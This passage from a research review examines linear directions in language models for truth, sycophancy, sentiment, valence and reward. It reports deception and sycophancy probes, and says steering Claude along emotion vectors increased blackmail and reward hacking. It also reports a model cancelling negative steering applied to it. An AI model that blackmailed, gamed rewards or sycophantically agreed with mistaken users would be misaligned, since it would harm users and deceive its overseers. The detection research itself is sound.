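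The weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of training and test datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine always accounted for at least 95 per cent, while the ordinary cosine sometimes accounted for as little as 1 per cent.

Ying and colleagues leave a full theory of this relationship to future work, but part of the explanation follows from the formula. The quantity uᵀΣv is the covariance between the scores that the two probes give to the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. A probe fitted to the test domain separates true from false statements there almost perfectly, and another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will usually separate them too.

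The close fit thus reflects how linear probes behave and does not explain why a model represents two kinds of truth similarly. It does correct earlier arguments that inferred separate notions of truth from nearly perpendicular probes. Stretching the coordinates of activation space also changes the ordinary cosine but not the weighted one. However, computing the weighted cosine requires a probe already fitted to the new domain, so researchers can't use it to anticipate failures on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

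### Erasing and steering along truth directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by removing them one at a time. They fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted a new probe to what remained. The first five directions found this way were all fairly accurate across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The researchers then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally fitted probes to single domains. Most of these single-domain probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

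A second experiment used LEACE, which removes all the information about a label that a linear probe could read. Erasing one kind of truth would not affect transfer between the others if each kind had its own direction, but it would erase every kind if they all depended on one shared direction. The results fell between these extremes. Probes could no longer separate true from false statements of the erased kind, but probes fitted to each of the other kinds were still perfect on that kind. Transfer between those other kinds survived for some pairs and failed for others.

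A mathematical model fitted to these results assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. This pattern is closer to a relational structure than to a single axis, but more connected than a set of unrelated directions.

None of this shows which directions affect what a model writes. Ying and colleagues therefore steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. The researchers measured how steering changed the difference in log probability:

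change = (log P(correct) − log P(wrong)) with steering − (log P(correct) − log P(wrong)) without it

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The correct answer therefore became about 5 per cent more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case, and about 7 per cent less likely in the second. Where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. The helpful directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely.

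These effects are small, and the test favoured the domain-specific directions because many of them came from datasets of facts and the test questions were also factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would also steer models in conversations with mistaken users, where a general direction might have an advantage. Still, the result fits the example of the direction (1, 1), and Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that the general direction is a sum of narrower ones and that only the narrower ones affect the output. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

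### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared post-trained models with their base versions. In two Llama base models, probes fitted to ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After post-training, this fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The probe directions for ordinary truth and sycophancy also became less similar. The researchers suggest that this separation may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic.

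The evidence for that explanation is limited. The comparison shows that the representations and behaviour both differ, but not that one difference causes the other. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share more than these results suggest. Pandey studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model's heads were ranked first by how much their output changed when a user stated a wrong belief, then by how much it changed when a standalone statement was false. In the typical model, the two rankings shared about two thirds of their top heads. Silencing the shared heads in a small Gemma model raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from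 28 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy on standalone facts hardly changed (69 and 70 per cent), so the heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, but it doesn't seem to need them to judge facts.

Pandey's probes transferred from sycophancy to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in the fourth, which was the smallest. Pandey's explanation is that ordinary probes overfit to details of one task, whereas a difference in means captures what the tasks share. This is hard to assess because one appendix attributes the Gemma result to a difference in means in a smaller subspace, while another describes the probe as logistic regression on the full activations.

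A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Pandey's probe reads the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, and its label is whether the user is wrong. Ying and colleagues' probe reads the answer itself, and its label is whether the model has abandoned its earlier answer. Both results would be correct if the model represents a user's mistake much like any other false statement but represents its own concession differently.

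Pandey also found that training can greatly reduce sycophancy without changing much of this shared structure. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which share a base model, sycophancy fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. In a Mistral model, training against sycophancy reduced it from 28 to 2 per cent, while the AUROC for transfer to false statements stayed at about 0.84.

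### Truth on "opposite day"

Context should sometimes change whether a statement counts as true. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more plausible after "Four children are playing in some water". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on such pairs in older Llama 2 and OLMo models. Relevant sentences generally changed the probes' output, but unrelated ones often did too. Moving the activations for the first sentence along the truth direction also changed the probes' output for the second. This suggests that the direction plays some part, though not necessarily the only one, in how the model draws conclusions.

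Lampinen and colleagues studied how a model represents facts that a conversation should not change. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. For each yes-no question, they ran the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. This let them examine how the model represents even answers it would not have chosen. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting which word was used.

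They fitted a logistic regression that gives each question q and answer a a score, φ(q, a), which is higher for answers classed as factual. They then added up the differences between correct and incorrect answers:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

The correct answer to whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space is "No". If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If those scores later change to −1 and 1, it adds −2. A negative total means that the probe tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

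In the first test, a user tells the model that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model answers that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model too.

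Lampinen and colleagues think it plausible that this first probe tracked which answer the model treated as correct behaviour, which is normally the true answer. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent on opposite day, so its behaviour and the probe reversed together. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that linear probes can predict whether a model will answer "True" or "False" even when the prompt tells it to lie.

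To find a more robust direction, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new probe to examples from both ordinary prompts and "opposite day" prompts, which told the model to reverse true and false answers. They labelled every example by the real facts, so the probe had to rank true answers above false ones under both kinds of prompt. They used this probe in all their later experiments on truth.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

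The researchers then replayed two conversations that people or other models had produced. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After both conversations, the probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but the margin became negative for questions related to the conversation.

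The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows its accuracy on each set of questions.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

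The labels for consciousness need some caution because the researchers count the model's denials of having conscious experiences as factual, which is disputed. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous, and the reading reversed in that conversation too.

Several variations help narrow down the cause. A conversation that Gemma produced itself had much the same effect as a replayed one, so the reversal did not depend on who wrote the text. When the replayed text was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction had much less effect than the conversations. The readings hardly moved after the model wrote a user-requested story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after a story about a conscious language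 model named Gemma.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little reliable change. This may be because larger models adapt more to context, or because the smallest model was worse at processing a long conversation. The researchers could not repeat these tests on the Qwen3 model, whose accuracy on the consciousness questions was close to guessing even without a conversation.

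Lampinen and colleagues also found that a long conversation could reverse the effect of steering. They used a direction found just before the answer that normally pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed the model towards "No" on questions about chakras, though it still had roughly its usual effect after the consciousness conversation. A steering result from one long conversation may therefore not hold in another. The experiment used a different direction from those the researchers read at the answer word, so it does not show whether those directions affect behaviour.

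### Changed belief, role-play or a poor probe?

The argument between two copies suggests that the reversals probably did not come from a change in what the model takes to be true, at least if a belief is supposed to last longer than one message. The readings also responded quickly to a correction. When the user said that the chakras conversation had been an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies, they moved a good way back towards the correct answers. They did not recover fully, so the earlier messages still had some influence.

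Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the reversals as role-play, in which the model's representations adapt to the character it is playing. This also fits the weak effect of stories, because the author of a story about life inside the sun does not claim that anyone lives there. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model also represents traits such as assertiveness differently depending on its persona.

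A third possibility is that the probe has all along measured which answer the current speaker would sincerely give, rather than truth alone. Outside a conversation, the speaker is a helpful assistant, so this is usually the true answer. A character who claims to be a god would give different answers about chakras but could still agree that sound does not travel through a vacuum. This explanation is compatible with role-play, since it describes what the direction represents while the model plays a role. Fitting the probe to opposite-day examples would not rule it out, because a speaker who reverses answers as a game does not sincerely believe the reversed answers.

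Researchers need evidence from behaviour as well as probes to tell whether a model believes a claim or is only playing a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used both to study false claims that historical figures would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in the ether, a substance thought to carry light. It measured how far each kind of training moved a claim's probe reading on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also tested whether the model defended the claim when challenged and used it in later reasoning.

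The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in other areas too. That row uses different claims from the other rows, and its probe figure is for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
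|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on answers written in character made the model speak convincingly as the historical figure, but it usually gave up the figure's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. This looks much more like performance than belief. The other two kinds of training changed behaviour far more, and by similar amounts, although one shifted the probe readings more than twice as far as the other. Probe readings are therefore only a rough guide to how committed a model is to a claim. Across individual claims, the reading correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended the claim.

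Telling the model to play a historical figure also had little effect on the probe, which seems to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from what was measured. Lampinen and colleagues compared two answers to the same question, so a small shift could reverse their order, whereas the historical experiment measured how close the probe's scores for false claims came to its scores for true ones. For all 15 figures, the prompts did raise the scores of false claims the figure would have believed, relative to other false claims. The chakras conversation also showed the model repeatedly making the relevant claims, which a prompt that only describes a character does not. Challenging the model after that conversation, and testing whether it reasons from its new answers, would show whether the reversed readings come with any lasting commitment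 to those answers.

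## Do sentiment and valence reduce to one direction?

Experiments confirm that a sentiment direction is easy to find and works on many kinds of text, but it accounts for only part of the difference between a positive text and a negative one. Sentiment looks like a good candidate for a single direction because it runs between two opposites and readers mostly agree on whether a film review is favourable. In 2023, before these experiments, Tigges and colleagues reported that one direction captures most of sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, long out-of-date models. A similar direction for good and bad outcomes also gives readings that depend on how the model learned of the outcome.

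### A direction from sixty adjectives

Tigges and colleagues built short film reviews from a template, varying only an adjective and a verb. Each prompt ended with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model had to continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Thirty positive and thirty negative adjectives were enough to find a direction in GPT-2 that also gave plausible sentiment scores on ordinary web text.

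To test whether models use this direction, the researchers swapped the projections of positive and negative reviews onto it (directional patching) and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The table gives the share of flipped answers for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The most effective method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as much as possible.

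| Method | Template reviews | Real film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, one direction | 100% | 53.5% |
| The same search, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| The same search, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Patching along a random direction did almost nothing, so the effect does not come from merely disturbing the model. Extra dimensions did not help, as one would expect if a single direction carries sentiment. But they made the results on real reviews clearly worse, which suggests that the search overfitted to details of the template. A search trained on real reviews might still benefit from a second dimension. Even the best direction left almost half of the answers on real reviews unchanged.

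The reading for a word can also change between layers. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" had a negative reading in GPT-2's early layers and a positive one in later layers. Across 27 examples of negation, 78 to 100 per cent of readings flipped between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method used to find the direction. Truth probes also handled negation correctly only in later layers.

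### Sentiment stored at commas

For the best-known result from this work, an ablation, Tigges and colleagues selected real film reviews that contained a comma and that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered it to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model lost 76 per cent of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

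When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model seems to collect the sentiment of nearby words there and use it later, a pattern they call the summarization motif. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which removes everything that distinguishes one comma from another, lowered accuracy by 19 points. For this task, nearly all of the useful information at commas therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

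The model relied more on punctuation when the relevant phrase was further away. In stories about characters who love or hate parties, patching the full stop after a preference phrase had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens after the phrase, this ratio rose to 1.15.

Tigges and colleagues left open whether sentiment has only one direction. They asked whether the one they found was universal or just the main component of several directions for different tasks, and they suspected that it could be split into more specific directions.

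### One shared direction, many individual differences

Positive and negative texts usually differ in topic and style as well as in sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, used matched texts to control for this. They started from 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o wrote up each event with a good and a bad outcome in eight styles: four tones, including formal and casual, and four audiences, including specialists and children. For each event and style, the researchers then subtracted one activation from the other:

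Δ = (activation for the positive version) − (activation for the negative version)

Averaging these differences gave a shared sentiment direction. It generalised well to new events, where the average difference for the tones or the audiences had a cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with it in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. But when Du and colleagues removed this direction from the individual differences, those differences kept 83 to 91 per cent of their length.

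Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever individual pairs do not have in common. For example, if two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which lies along the shared direction. But each difference has a length of √5 (about 2.24), and removing the shared part leaves a length of 2, or 89 per cent of the original. By the same arithmetic, the figures from Du and colleagues imply that a typical individual difference has a cosine of only about 0.42 to 0.55 with the shared direction.

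Part of the remainder concerns what happened, because the two versions of an event describe different outcomes, such as a well-informed guest and one who had to wait. The remainder therefore does not show that most of the sentiment lies elsewhere. Another part depends on style. Du and colleagues could identify the tone or audience from the remainder more accurately than with shuffled labels. Both texts in a pair have the same style, so anything that style contributes equally to both cancels in the subtraction. The remaining effect of style is that the model represents the difference between good and bad outcomes differently in, for example, formal and casual writing.

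The researchers also used the tone-related parts of the remainder to steer a Llama model. In blind comparisons, the steered text matched the target tone better 92.8 per cent of the time, and 98.7 per cent of the evaluated texts kept the requested sentiment. Steering with these parts therefore changes tone while mostly preserving sentiment. The results are good evidence that sentiment and tone interact, but weaker evidence that the model has several competing sentiment directions.

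### Why neutral texts fall off the line

In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that converts sentences into vectors for comparison, not a chat model. They found that neutral sentences lay to one side of the line from negative to positive, so the whole set curved like a banana. If sentiment were only a position on a line, the neutral sentences would have fallen on that line, between the negative and positive ones.

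The curve made little difference in practice. A direction computed from literary texts, including fairy tales by Hans Christian Andersen and old Danish hymns, gave scores that correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of Facebook posts, compared with 0.68 for a direction computed from the posts themselves.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar shape in a Gemma and a Mistral model. They trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of emotions, using Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. They then drew a map using accuracy as distance, so emotions that were hard to tell apart lay close together. The map was V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Psychologists find this shape in human ratings of valence and arousal (how calm or excited an emotion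 is), because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be arousing. Choi and Weber call the curvature modest and say straight lines approximate it well.

They also estimate that the distances between 20 emotions in the Gemma model spread over about 17 dimensions. This figure may result more from the measure than from the emotions. The classifiers averaged over 90 per cent accuracy, so most emotions were almost equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points need 19 dimensions whatever they represent.

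Tigges and colleagues found another direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative, which helps explain why one direction can work well on a V. If the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is charge, a positive text might lie at (1, 1), a negative one at (−1, 1) and a neutral one at (0, 0). The difference between the positive and negative texts is (2, 0), so the sentiment direction does not depend on charge and still ranks the three texts correctly. But a railway timetable at (0, 0) has the same sentiment coordinate as a review at (0, 1) that mixes high praise with harsh criticism. Lyngbaek and colleagues leave open what sets their neutral sentences apart, so charge may not fully explain the banana.

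The same plane can also be described with one direction for positive texts, (1, 1), and one for negative texts, (−1, 1). Tigges and colleagues conclude that there is no definite answer to whether a model has a single sentiment direction running from negative to positive or a separate direction for each.

### What remains after removal

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, found that removing a valence direction can leave almost all the information about sentiment in place. They wrote short stories evoking nine emotional categories, averaged a Qwen3 model's activations for each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. A logistic regression probe on the full activations distinguished positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.909. A new probe trained after they removed the valence direction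 reached 0.907. This drop was tiny, though larger than the drop from removing random directions.

The explanation is redundancy. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, each 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. If we delete the first, a new probe can use the second and do just as well, but an old probe that used only the first would be useless. Retraining therefore tests whether the information is still present anywhere in the activation, while keeping the old probe tests whether that probe depended on the deleted direction. A model's later layers are like the old probe, because nobody retrains them after an ablation.

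In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a valence direction of the same kind at every layer and token without retraining the classifier, and accuracy dropped much more. On film reviews, it fell from 88 to 82 per cent in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 84 to 69 per cent and 88 to 50 per cent in two Qwen3 models. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. A classifier that gave the same answer to every review would also score about 50 per cent, so the fall to 50 does not prove that the information had disappeared. Radwan also reports that adding the direction steers Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma ones, so sentiment classification in the Qwen3 models depended on a direction that did not steer them.

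Another complication is that activations usually vary more along emotion directions than along random ones, so removing an emotion direction disturbs the model more than removing a random one. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in two small Qwen2.5 models. Scores along eight emotion directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. But removing the subspace that contains these directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than an equally large random change did. On film reviews, the extra drop was about 0.6 points in both models, which was not statistically significant.

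However, Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion removal so that it changed the models' activations by the same amount as removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Their comparison shows how much damage each change does for its size, but not how well the models would classify text with no access to the emotion directions.

### Emotion concepts in Claude and two open models

Comparing many emotions shows more clearly how valence ranks among the ways they differ. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified vectors for 171 emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings and tests them in two open models. According to that summary, the 171 vectors varied most along a direction that correlated at 0.81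 with human ratings of valence, and next most along one that correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Steering Claude along emotion vectors changed its preferences and increased misbehaviour such as blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

These correlations show that valence is the largest single difference among the emotion vectors, but they don't show that the other differences are unimportant. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, for example, but they have different causes and lead people to act differently. At a correlation of 0.81, valence ratings also leave about a third of the variation along the leading direction unexplained.

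In their replication, van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for every one of the 171 emotions without naming the emotion. They then ran both models on both sets of stories. At the best layer, the leading direction correlated with valence at 0.72 to 0.83, close to the figure for Claude. The correlation for arousal depended more on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's.

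The layers where the leading direction correlated with valence differed between models. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero in the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories, and later collapsed. Yet the overall pattern of similarities among Gemma's emotion vectors hardly changed during the collapse. Perhaps Gemma still represented valence, but some other difference among the emotions had become larger.

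The valence direction also changed from layer to layer. In Apertus with its own stories, the absolute cosine between the valence directions of any two layers never exceeded 0.49. This fits a relational structure better than a foundational axis, because much of the pattern among the emotions persists across layers while the direction that best matches valence changes. But nine stories per emotion may be too few to estimate a direction precisely, and van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that some of the instability could be noise. They did not test steering, so their results support the findings about geometry but not those about behaviour.

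### Good news in a text and good outcomes for a model

The emotional tone of a text can differ from how well things are going for the model that reads it. Suppose a model whose task is to win at chess loses, and its opponent writes "What a beautiful win!" The text is positive but the outcome is bad for the model, so a sentiment direction should give a high reading and a direction for the model's own success should give a low one.

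Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, propose that models have a direction of the second kind. Functional welfare is their term for an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, to train several models in a maze. The maze's tiles were emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. They then computed one vector from moves that led to reward and another from moves that led to punishment.

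The punishment vector raised the probability of words about failure and impossibility, and it aligned with negative emotions. When Han and colleagues steered models with it on unrelated tasks, the models gave negative reports about themselves, became less certain, refused more often and repeatedly backtracked in their reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Supervised training on the maze gave largely similar results. The effects also appeared in models that had never trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning uses an existing axis. They do not claim that models experience welfare.

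The reward and punishment vectors were nearly opposite, but only in some layers. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the cosine was −0.947 in the layer where the vectors were most opposed but averaged −0.21 across layers, according to the original figures cited in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The method itself produces some opposition, because Han and colleagues compared each outcome (reward, punishment or an ordinary path tile) with the average of the other two. Three equally different outcomes would already give a cosine of −0.5.

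### The same outcome, with and without warning

Li and colleagues tested whether the reading along a good–bad direction measures how good an outcome is. They used a text maze in which the model makes fifteen moves. At a set point, an unavoidable wind carries it onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, the model receives a message three moves earlier saying which tile the wind will carry it to. Each of these runs is paired with one that has the same wind but no message.

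After the wind, the environment returns the change in score, either as a signed number or in a sentence, so the model's input includes the outcome even if there was no warning. If the direction measures how good the outcome is, it should work equally well for both formats, with or without a warning.

The researchers computed the difference in means between good and bad outcomes on 100 maze layouts and tested it on 200 others. They summarised transfer by how much of the AUROC above chance survived in the new condition:

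retained share = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

The table gives the original and new AUROC for each comparison, with the retained share in brackets.

| Model | Number to sentence, both unannounced | Announced to unannounced, both with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.670 to 0.648 (0.87) | 0.830 to 0.580 (0.24) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 to 0.667 (0.87) | 0.827 to 0.598 (0.30) |
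| Gemma-3-4B | 0.579 to 0.626 (1.61) | 0.751 to 0.584 (0.34) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.942 to 0.930 (0.97) | 0.886 to 0.711 (0.55) |

The direction transferred well from numbers to sentences, so it does not depend on the exact form of the report. Transfer from sentences to numbers varied more between models, with retained shares from 0.37 in Gemma to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B. Transfer from announced to unannounced outcomes was much weaker in every model.

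Part of this weakness arises because unannounced outcomes are harder to read with any direction. In Qwen3-4B, a direction computed from unannounced runs had an AUROC of 0.670 on other unannounced runs, which is 0.17 above chance. The announced direction's AUROC of 0.580 is 0.08 above chance, so it retains 47 per cent of that performance, instead of 24 per cent. The same correction gives about 50 per cent for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and no loss for Gemma. The history of an outcome still matters in three of the four models, but less than the retained shares in the table suggest.

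Li and colleagues also edited transcripts to see which sentence the reading depended on. They took matched runs with good and bad outcomes, swapped one sentence between them and left everything else unchanged. The effect is

flipped fraction = 1 − (good–bad gap after the swap) / (good–bad gap before the swap)

A flipped fraction of 0 means the swap made no difference, 1 means it eliminated the gap, and anything higher means it reversed the gap. In one pair, the gap was 16.51. Swapping the announcements changed it to −5.09, while swapping the reports of where the wind had put the model only reduced it to 14.92. Across all 300 layouts in Qwen3-4B, the flipped fraction averaged 1.09 for the announcements and 0.18 for the landing reports.

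This shows that the reading depends heavily on a sentence from several moves earlier. But in this experiment the announcement was the only sentence that named the tile, while the landing reports gave only a coordinate, which the model would have to look up on the board. A fairer test would compare the announcement with a plain statement of the score.

If the direction measures expected value, the gap between good and bad should also grow as the wind approaches. With a discount of 5 per cent per move, a reward of 15 is worth about 12.9 (15 × 0.95³) three moves ahead and 14.25 one move ahead. The gap grew in both base Qwen3 models and in GPT-OSS-20B, but shrank in Gemma.

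### Steering without normal reliance

A bad announcement lowered Qwen3-4B's projection onto this direction by about 3.4 on average. When Li and colleagues applied the same shift in runs with no announcement, it changed 3.8 per cent of the model's moves, while random directions changed at most 1 per cent each. At six times the strength, it changed about half of the moves, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for random directions, so the direction can steer behaviour. But a bad announcement changed about 41 per cent of moves, so the shift it causes along this direction reproduces only a small part of its effect.

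To test whether the model normally relies on the direction, the researchers removed it at three layers and measured how differently the model behaved after good and bad announcements. Their measure, total variation distance, compares the probabilities of the four possible moves:

distance = ½ × the sum over the four moves of |P(move after good news) − P(move after bad news)|

The difference in behaviour between announcements is 0 if they lead to the same behaviour and 1 if they never lead to the same move. In Qwen3-4B, removing the direction lowered this difference from 0.239 to 0.235, a reduction of 1.8 per cent that could be due to chance. The model's response to an announcement therefore depends very little on this direction, at least at the layers tested. The researchers intervened only at the token where the model chose its move, so later layers could have recovered the information from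 earlier tokens. Gemma seems to rely on its direction somewhat more, since a related intervention reduced the difference from about 0.51 to 0.45.

### What changes after reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the maze using Han and colleagues' released configuration and repeated the tests. The training reproduced the near-opposite reward and punishment vectors, whose cosine fell as low as −0.948. The table shows what happened to Li and colleagues' own good–bad direction. The future reward row shows how much the direction added to predictions of the remaining reward, beyond what position, progress and similar information already predicted.

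| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from numbers to sentences | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Transfer from announced to unannounced outcomes | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Gap flipped by swapping announcements | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Share in predicting future reward | 3% | 38% |
| Effect of announcements lost after removal | 1.8% | 19% |

After training, the direction was much more informative about future reward, and the model relied on it more. Announcements also had less effect on behaviour after training (a distance of 0.113, down from 0.239), so the 19 per cent is a share of a smaller total. In absolute terms, removing the direction reduced the distance by 0.022, up from 0.004. The size of these changes depends on the training procedure. In another run with a different batch size and schedule, the direction's share in predicting future reward rose to only 9 per cent.

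The direction still gave different readings for announced and unannounced outcomes. Li and colleagues conclude that it is related to value but does not simply measure how good the known outcome is. It could still measure valence in a sense that includes expectation, since such a measure should depend on what came before the outcome. For example, a worker who has expected a bonus for weeks may feel differently on payday from one who receives the same bonus as a surprise.

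The result also applies less clearly to the axis that Han and colleagues proposed, because Li and colleagues used a different contrast to find their direction. When Li and colleagues extracted reward vectors with Han and colleagues' released procedure, the difference between those vectors retained 75 per cent of its AUROC above chance across announcement conditions after training, compared with 22 per cent before. Training may therefore produce a direction that depends much less on history, provided that researchers use the right method to extract it.

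### Whose good and bad?

In the maze, the outcome always happens to the model, so the experiment cannot show whether the direction represents the model's own situation or good and bad things in general. Berg and Kaiser (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They computed a valence vector from first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. A model then wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the model on the finished text again, steering it only during the passages about one zone. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would choose.

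The text was the same in every condition. The only difference was in the stored results of the model's earlier processing, which its attention steps use when it handles later tokens. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the strength. The effect was clear in five of seven models, and random directions had much smaller effects.

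Steering moved the model's own choice by almost the same amount when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya instead of the model, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. It also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly attaches a value to the place, which then affects predictions about anyone's choice. This fits a representation of things as good or bad better than a record of how the model itself is doing.

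OLMo-2 represented valence well before valence had much influence on its choices. The valence vectors were almost the same at every stage of training, with cosines close to 1, but steering with them hardly affected the base model's choices. The effect appeared mainly during preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one.

Berg and Kaiser also gave the post-trained OLMo model a tool that could cancel steering. The model used it on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7 per cent under random steering and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. When given a tool that applied positive steering, the model used it in 13.5 per cent of conversations, not significantly more than the 10 per cent without any steering. The model therefore acted to end the negative state but did not seek out the positive one.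 However, the negative steering was still active when the model decided whether to cancel it, so it could have directly raised the probability of calling a tool named "reset", just as a refusal direction can raise the probability of the word "No".

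## Do refusal, truth and sentiment share one good-bad axis?

The evidence suggests that models use many of the same mechanisms to judge different subjects, but that the directions for those judgments only partly overlap, and refusal fits this pattern poorly. This is a weaker claim than saying that the directions for refusal, truth and sentiment all lie close to one good–bad axis. Most of the experiments so far studied the three separately, but a few results connect them. A punishment vector from a maze task made models refuse more, and probes fitted to factual truth also worked on ethical statements.

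### The valence-assent axis

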